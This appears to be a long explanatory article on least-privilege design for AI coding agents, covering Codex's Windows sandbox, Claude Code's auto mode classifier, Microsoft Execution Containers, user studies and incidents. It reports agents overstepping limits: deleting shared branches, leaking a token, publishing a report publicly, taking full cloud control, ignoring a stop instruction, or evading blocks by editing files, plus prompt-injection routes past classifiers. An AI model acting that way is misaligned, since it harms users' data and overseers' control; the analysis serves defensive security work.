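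Codex runs as Ana, and on Windows it could not reliably start a program under another account with a restricted token. To run a command, Codex therefore starts a small helper program as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and runs the command.

This resembles Android's practice of giving every app its own user ID. Another advantage on Windows is that Microsoft treats the separation between user accounts as a security boundary.

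The separation is deliberately incomplete. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's personal folders. An agent with that restriction would fail at many ordinary tasks, so the setup program gives the sandbox accounts read access to the real user's profile. A command running under the offline account can open Ana's photographs, but it can't change them or send them anywhere.

The result is more complicated than OpenAI's sandboxes for other systems. It uses three programs where one would have been enough, and it needs an administrator at least once. In 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the weaker prototype as an option. Wiesen concluded from the project that securing a coding agent is very different from securing an ordinary application, because the agent has to work with the tools developers use.

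### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise have used bypass mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxing was safer but needed new configuration for each new task. A classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow a proposed action, needs very little setup.

#### What skips the classifier

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a particular command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands run without review. It keeps narrow permissions, such as one to run the project's tests.

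Most read-only actions, such as searching the code, need no review. The agent can edit files freely inside the project, where the user can inspect the changes afterwards and undo them through version control. Claude Code makes exceptions for files that could give the agent more power later, including its own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens.

#### Two stages of review

Most other actions go to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage outputs only yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block uncertain cases. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage processes the same input with step-by-step reasoning, which clears many of the false alarms. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

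The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification couldn't sway the decision. It also left out the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent if any of it looks like prompt injection.

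Much of the classifier's work is interpreting what the user authorised. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a project). Claude found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The classifier is supposed to block such a command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion would be hard to undo.

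Permission given in conversation has to be equally specific. If Ana wants the agent to overwrite the shared history of a branch, she has to name the branch, and her approval covers only that one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" remains in force until she withdraws it. But Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen, because a remark can drop out of a very long conversation.

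#### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either threshold.

In automated runs, nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached the limit, but the current version continues without the blocked action. If the classifier returns no decision, perhaps because it timed out, Claude Code refuses the action. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

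When an action needs approval, such as leaving the sandbox, Codex can send the request to a reviewing agent instead of the user, but this is off by default. Cursor's classifier likewise handles the commands that can't run in the sandbox. Claude Code's default setup, by contrast, has no sandbox to limit what a mistakenly approved action can do. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and in July the documentation for Cursor's *Run Modes* carried the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary", which is much the same as what Microsoft had once said of UAC.

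#### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Team customers got it first, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. All three groups had to turn it on themselves.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic left larger customers on manual approval so their administrators could review the change, and planned to switch them to auto mode within about a month.

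The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans. By November, the documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, from Claude Code version 2.1.283. Enterprise administrators, who in August had to act to make auto mode their company's default, now have to choose another starting mode or disable auto mode if they don't want it as the default.

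Claude Code still starts in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for automated runs with no mode set. In those runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Wiesen had to assemble a sandbox from old Windows components because nobody had built one for agents. In June 2026, Microsoft announced that it was building one. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools for writing agent policies that Windows enforces.

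The policy states which files and network domains the agent's code may use. If the developer of Ana's agent lists only her project folder and the package registry, Windows should stop the malicious installation script from reading her photographs, not just from uploading them. Developers don't have to deal with tokens or firewall rules themselves.

The same policy can apply to different kinds of isolation. Process isolation runs the code in a restricted process on the user's desktop, and Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because it is fast. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account with its own desktop and clipboard, so the agent can't read what the user copies or send clicks to the user's windows. Session isolation suits agents that work alongside someone for hours. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, such as running untrusted code.

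Microsoft began gradually rolling out process isolation to Windows 11 computers with the optional update of 27 August 2026. In the update's notes, it also described a preview feature for tagging agent processes. An authorised program can attach an identifier to an agent's access token. Windows protects the identifier and copies it to every program the agent starts. When one of those programs signs in to an online service through Windows' account manager, the request includes the identifier.

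A tag helps people work out afterwards who did what, but it doesn't restrict anything. Without one, the actions of an agent running under Ana's account look exactly like Ana's own. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* presents this distinction as a future benefit for companies, whose identity system will be able to separate an employee's actions from those of their agent.

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot CLI had adopted process isolation by the June announcement. OpenClaw, an agent that people run continuously on their own computers, had also adopted it for its main components on Windows. The chip company NVIDIA built the Windows version of OpenShell, its software for running agents, on MXC, and the makers of Hermes Agent planned to use both. For OpenAI, Wiesen said only that working with Microsoft allowed the company to "explore new patterns" for running code safely, which leaves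 open whether Codex will keep its own sandbox.

Companies will be able to require agents to run in the containers on computers they manage. On a home computer, each agent's developer decides whether to use them, as developers did with the sandbox for Mac apps sold outside Apple's store.

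## How people use agent permissions: usage data, experiments and incidents

Most published figures on how people handle agent permissions come from Anthropic, many of them from its August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. There, Anthropic argued that many users click through permission prompts without reading them, and that a classifier would protect them better. Independent surveys and experiments from 2026 support the first claim more clearly than the second.

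### Approvals, refusals and standing permissions

When Anthropic introduced auto mode early in 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. It did not explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different periods or kinds of prompt. Like Microsoft's figures for UAC, these rates don't show whether people read the prompts.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may read a plan more closely than a single command because it describes in ordinary language what will happen to their project. They also have more reason to reject a plan, since that is a normal way to ask for a different one, while refusing a command mostly holds up the work.

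Many users had set up Claude Code to prompt them less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any use of a programming language such as Python. Depending on whether those are percentages of rule-writers or of all active users, either about half or almost all of the rule-writers had in effect allowed the agent to run any code.

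A Python rule is broad because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. Suppose Ana gets tired of approving `python resize_photos.py` and writes the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with `python`. The agent can now resize her photos without asking, but it can also write a Python program that deletes them and run it without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of agent permission systems, notes that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts the agent to do.

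Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it groups people who stopped the prompts for a single harmless command with people who never see a prompt. The clearer figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, though a few heavy users could account for much of that share. All these figures predate the change of default in August.

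### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

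Anthropic concluded that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Monitoring also works poorly against actions that take effect immediately, such as deletions, because people usually notice them too late.

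Evidence from outside Anthropic also comes largely from Claude Code. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, found that in 83% of the longest turns, people were involved for at most 30% of the time. But it defined a turn as the work between two human inputs, so a very long turn is almost certain to have little human involvement.

Surveys cover more products but rely on self-reports. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who said this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

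Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance. Code review can't fully make up for this, because it doesn't reveal everything an agent did. If an agent uploads a password while fixing a bug, the finished code may look perfect.

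Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. This suggests that warning developers about risky approvals is unlikely to be enough, though it doesn't show that hearing about problems makes people careless. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

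*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), another survey, found that 48% of 107 software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they paid more attention when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

### The planted-command experiment

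Approval rates can't replace a test with planted requests. Anthropic ran an experiment much like such a test, and it provides the company's strongest evidence about users' attention to permission prompts. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

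The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published enough figures to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column shows that these testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the tester would have had to answer a prompt at every step.

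Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but it could also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get through more of them. Anthropic did not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random, which would have helped to rule this out.

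The main objection to the experiment is that the testers weren't working on their own code and may have assumed that nobody would let a study damage anything. Developers might read more carefully if their own files were at risk, so 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands people catch in their own work. The decline during a session is more likely to occur in real work too, because in the earlier replication of a habituation study, people grew used to security dialogs even when ignoring them cost money.

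Anthropic also did not report how often these testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, like Claude Code's users in general, then refusing 13.6% of the dangerous ones would mean that they noticed the danger some of the time, but if they refused 13.6% of both, they weren't telling dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. Nor did Anthropic report how many of the study's harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

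### Two experiments in which people caught more

People did much better in two smaller experiments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review an agent's requests. Some of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, an approved recipient, but it copied the raw invoice data into that file several steps earlier.

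Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
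| The same facts, organised to show what the action would lead to | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information seems to have helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since approvals fell by 31 percentage points for harmful requests and only six for harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from organising them was small enough that it could be due to chance. The best prompt also took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest one, or 28 minutes over a day with 100 prompts.

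*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these.

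These results don't contradict the 13.6%. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and more than a third of those in Yan's went beyond what the user had asked for, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Each participant also saw only 12 or 18 requests. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to a normal working day. Yan's measure of success is debatable, because a user might welcome an action they hadn't requested. For example, of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

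Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved 46% of the actions that went too far. So a filter that flags the right actions may achieve little if it then asks a person to decide. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks the action and tells the agent why.

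In the other group, people wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel safer. The comparison is imperfect, because they saw prompts only where their own rules called for them, and Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising.

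### How often auto mode is wrong

Auto mode's classifier can err by blocking a harmless action, which wastes time, or by allowing a harmful one. To measure how often it makes the first mistake, Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. Its fast first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%.

Anthropic measured the second kind using 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

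In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the action as dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was an improvement for people who used bypass mode but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checked every action.

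*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested this weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, such as which files a cleanup should cover. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. This was partly because 37% of all the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. An agent that couldn't find the usual command for deleting something sometimes got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

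Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. It therefore can't be used as an error rate for ordinary work. They had run the test by April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it is protecting. Outside firms have also attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, getting some attacks past the classifier in one exercise and none in another.

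Willison accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation that it could stop prompt injection. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a second package that steals the user's data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

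#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare harm under auto mode and manual approval. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

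Unlike the experiments, this comparison covers real work, but it includes only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so the percentages could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, serious harm might occur in 24 of 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems might flag all 48. If they flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, most of them harmless, the share with serious harm would be 2.4%. If they flagged only 381 manual sessions in total, the share would be 6.3%. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions behind its figures, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation. People had also chosen their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work.

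### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. If attention falls as prompts accumulate, people should pay more attention to the remaining prompts, which would mostly concern attempts to go beyond the sandbox. Anthropic did not report whether people answered them better. Yan's filter removed eight of 18 prompts, but the people who had it were no more careful with the other ten.

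Sandboxes are useful for more than reducing prompts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and environment, and against depending solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards, although Claude Code's sandbox remains optional.

### What has gone wrong

Besides the deletion of branches on a shared server, Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, where other people might have been able to use it, and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributed all three incidents to an overeager model, not an attacker. It did not say which permission mode was on, so it is unclear from these cases whether permission prompts would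 have helped.

Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no separate program enforced it. A permission prompt in Claude Code, by contrast, blocks the command until somebody answers.

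Anthropic has also described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic picked these examples to promote auto mode, but they show how an agent can cause serious harm while trying to finish an ordinary task.

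The largest collection of incidents is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, for example in bypass mode. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. A few reports fall into both groups. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the script.

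These reports don't show how dangerous bypass mode is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's usage data can't reliably fill that gap. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the 290 reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, but the similar percentages don't establish that bypass mode is about as safe as any other, because the reports cover other agents and other periods. Sessions in bypass mode may also be much longer, with more chances for something to go wrong, or may more often take place inside a container, where little can. And people who lose files after turning off the safeguards may be too embarrassed to report it, or especially keen to warn others.

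### Why people turn the prompts off

Most people who explain why they use bypass mode or broad approvals complain about interruptions. One developer, who sometimes went straight to bypass mode, told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who read the requests and approved them manually, called it exhausting. A third said there was no way to get through all the requests.

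Others want to stop watching altogether. When Willison told a meetup of Claude Code users in October 2025 that they should always use bypass mode, the audience cheered, but nobody cheered when he said they should never use it. He had just finished three projects in 48 hours by leaving the agent to work while he did something else, and he would not otherwise have made time for them. Even a quick, well-written permission prompt would have made the agent stop and wait for him.

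Delegating may also change what people look for. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how attackers can deceive people through their agents, compares an agent's user to a manager. People who receive a suspicious email ask whether it is safe, but after delegating a task they ask whether it is done. If this is right, they may approve a dangerous command because it looks like progress, even if they aren't tired of prompts.

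Users have some reason to think that fewer interruptions will let them produce more. Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submitted about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode themselves, and developers who already submitted a lot of code may have been the most likely to switch because they had the most prompts to avoid. Pull request counts also don't measure code quality. To find out how much auto mode contributed, Anthropic would have to assign it to some users at random.

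Some companies found neither constant prompts nor bypass mode acceptable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which presents interviews that Anthropic published to promote auto mode, describes the case of Nuro, a self-driving company. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, one engineer had begun building a substitute that used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person.

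Even these enthusiasts keep manual control over some kinds of work. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, but he still checks each command himself when he works on live systems.

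## Which lessons from operating systems apply to agents

Even engineers who like auto mode go back to checking each command when a mistake would be expensive. Most people never make such choices and keep whatever setting the product came with. So if agents are to have less access in everyday use, the default has to provide it. The history of operating systems suggests an argument that it can:

1. Restrictive defaults lasted where somebody with power over software makers offered a workable path inside the limits.
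2. Somebody has that kind of power over agent products.
3. Most of the work people give to agents fits inside limits.
4. So restrictive defaults can last for agents too.

The earlier platforms support the claim about power and a workable path fairly well. UAC and targeted SELinux are exceptions, but they help the argument because they show that a default can last even when whoever sets it has less power than Apple has over iPhone apps.

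A bigger difficulty is that the companies' roles have changed. Microsoft set the default for Windows, and thousands of other companies had to adapt their programs to it. OpenAI both writes Codex and sets its default, so it could put the agent in a sandbox without persuading other companies. The makers of the tools and services that agents use may still have to change them, for example if a package won't install without internet access.

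A default lasts if people leave it on, whether or not it limits anything. Auto mode may well last, but unless people also use the optional sandbox, that would not be a success for least privilege.

### Who has power over agent makers

Apple and Microsoft can restrict an agent without its maker's consent, because its commands run on their operating systems. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the 2026 version of macOS automatically refuses when a program tries to read another developer's app data, whereas earlier versions asked the user. Users who want to allow the access have to do so in the privacy settings.

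Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a Mac user who found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. The user traced the difference to a built-in list of apps in macOS. An agent started from Terminal would presumably be blocked from the same folders, whoever made the agent, but it could still read photographs in an ordinary folder.

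Microsoft made its Execution Containers generally available in October 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". But on a home computer, the agent's developer still decides whether to use the containers.

Companies that make both an agent and its model can change the default for most users at once, as Anthropic did in August. They can also change how the model behaves. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which extra training made models less likely to pick a more powerful tool than the task required, without making them worse at using tools in general. A model maker could also demand safe defaults from other companies that build agents on its model. It would have less power to enforce this than Apple does, because those companies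 can switch to a rival's model or download an open one.

Employers have the most direct power, since they can impose settings that their staff can't change. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes parts of the company's own configuration. It permits the "read-only" and "workspace-write" sandbox modes but not full access, so employees can't turn the sandbox off. Codex can connect to expected websites, must ask about unfamiliar ones, and can't connect to `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. To avoid needless prompts, a rule lets Codex leave the sandbox to run two commands for viewing GitHub pull requests.

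An employer can restrict only the agents it knows about. In November, Microsoft introduced controls that find 60 types of agent on a company's Windows computers, including Claude Code and Codex, and let administrators restrict the unapproved ones (ThreatRoundup, *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs*, 2026). But *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that the planned policies for managing containers applied only to agents built to use containers. On Macs, employers can allow or forbid individual programs from macOS 27 (Waite, *WWDC26*, 2026). Freelancers, students and hobbyists usually have no administrator to do any of this.

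A registry of agent tools could act like an app store. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. Microsoft has previewed a registry on Windows computers that sends these connections through a relay, which can handle consent, keep records and enforce limits. The registry would have power over tool makers only if they needed it to reach customers. If people can easily connect a tool from elsewhere, its maker loses little by staying out of the registry, as Windows developers lost little by ignoring the Windows 8 store.

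The owner of an online service also has power, because it decides what each credential can do. If a service issues only tokens that give access to a customer's whole account, an agent maker can't create a narrower one and can only put a relay in front of the service to check each request.

### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 as a joint publication with the National Security Agency and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

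Much of the advice applies the 1975 principles. An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which is a fail-safe default. Checking permissions only when the agent starts is a risk, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The agencies also want organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools, stop them from changing their own privileges, and set an expiry date for access that one agent passes to another.

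Some of the agencies' advice is hard to reconcile with how companies use agents. The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. But Garner Health, one of the companies Vorwerck describes, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to the company's core systems, including those for sales, customer support and data. The agencies also say that outgoing network connections may need human approval. A coding agent makes so many of these that people asked about each one would get used to approving them without checking, which would make approval worthless.

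The guidance is voluntary, though a government or company could copy it into its purchasing contracts. Official US standards are further away. The law firm Pillsbury says an initiative on agents at NIST, the US standards agency, is in its early stages, and expects it to cover how to define and limit agents' permissions.

### How agents differ from apps

#### Nobody can list an agent's needs in advance

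A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can declare its permissions in a manifest, but *Ajar* (2026) points out that no manifest lists what an agent's task needs. This is why Wiesen rejected the Windows sandbox designed for store apps.

The kinds of access agents need resemble those that operating systems already control. *AgentBound* (2025) derived a set of permissions for agents by matching 16 uses with Android permissions and comparing the result with Apple's privacy controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends phone-style permissions for agents' tools, though it found that detailed permissions were still uncommon.

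Deciding which access a task justifies is harder. *SkillScope* (2026) examines skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, and shows that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. For example, uploading a report is fine if Ana asked the agent to share it, but not if she only asked for a spelling check. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites AuthBench, a test in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need.

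The principle of least privilege can't always determine which permissions an agent should get, because a task may have more than one minimal set. Somebody then has to choose between them. A set is minimal if removing any one permission makes the task impossible. Suppose an agent can fetch a sales report with either permission to read every file or permission to read and edit every report. Both choices are minimal, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such conflicts in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found them in 30–33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and in 3% of tasks for Google's services.

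An agent's user usually states the task in words before the work begins. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can therefore work out the permissions for each task, which no company could do by hand for every job its employees perform. With permissions set this way, an agent never receives credentials its task doesn't require, so it can't misuse them, however capable it becomes.

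*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises two objections. The task may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. Fixing the permissions before the agent reads any files or web pages would protect against many manipulated prompts, but not one that Ana pastes in herself. It would not resolve ambiguity, which also caused many of the classifier's mistakes.

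#### Much of an agent's power is online

A sandbox on Ana's laptop controls which files on the laptop her agent can access. If the agent also holds a token for all her GitHub repositories, the sandbox can block GitHub entirely or allow access to it. An ordinary sandbox that allows access can't distinguish a request to read one repository from a request to delete another.

Excess access was common online before agents were in use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to a repository), which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. It also cites a security vendor's finding that accounts in several cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. An agent that uses one of these accounts also gets the unused 99%.

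#### Text can redirect an agent

A reviewer can examine the version of an app that people will install, even though it may have flaws or hidden features. An agent's next action depends on what it reads, so its past good behaviour is weak evidence that it will behave well when it reads something new.

The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who tried to get into the network. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent does what it is asked. Fixed limits suit this problem because an agent without permission to delete logs can't delete them for anyone, whether or not the bad request is detected.

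#### Users can rewrite the settings

Most Vista users left UAC alone, but programmers know how to change their tools. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in bypass mode before auto mode became the default. Some programmers give up far more protection than a task requires. In *Permission issue of antigravity on Mac*, a post on Google's developer forum, aaron_wu complained that macOS was blocking commands from Google's agent, and a reply suggested giving the agent "Full Disk Access". The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that when an agent is started from Terminal, the user has to give that permission to Terminal itself, and so to other commands run there.

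Apple's privacy controls don't always let users change an agent's access. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a developer reported that macOS had shown a prompt about the agent's access to the Desktop, but the privacy settings didn't list the agent, so the developer couldn't correct the answer there.

An agent may also be able to change its own limits. Codex's sandbox prevents this by blocking changes to `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project, according to Wiesen.

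#### Agents look for another way

Old Windows programs often failed when they couldn't write to a folder. An agent can read the error and try something else, which makes a strict default less disruptive. But its next attempt may be more dangerous. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that such choices become more common after failures. So a refusal is useful only if the same limits apply to the agent's next attempt.

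#### Makers compete on autonomy

Anthropic advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default. Customers notice interruptions immediately but may never notice that an agent had too much access, so competition rewards makers more for removing prompts than for restricting access. A sandbox restricts access and also cuts the number of prompts, so a maker can sell it as a way to work without interruption.

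### Updating a dependency with the least access

Suppose Ana's website uses a package that resizes photographs, and a new version fixes a security flaw. She asks an agent to update the package, run the tests and open a pull request. The steps need different access:

| Step | Access it needs | Access it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current version | Read the project | The rest of Ana's files |
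| Download the new version | Write to the project, connect to the package registry | Other websites |
| Run the tests | Run the project's code, write temporary files | The internet, passwords and tokens |
| Commit the change | Write to Git's records | Changes to Git's settings and scripts |
| Open the pull request | Send one new branch to one repository | Other repositories, the main branch, permission to merge |

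No single setting fits every step. The download needs the internet, and the tests, which run the newly downloaded code, shouldn't have it.

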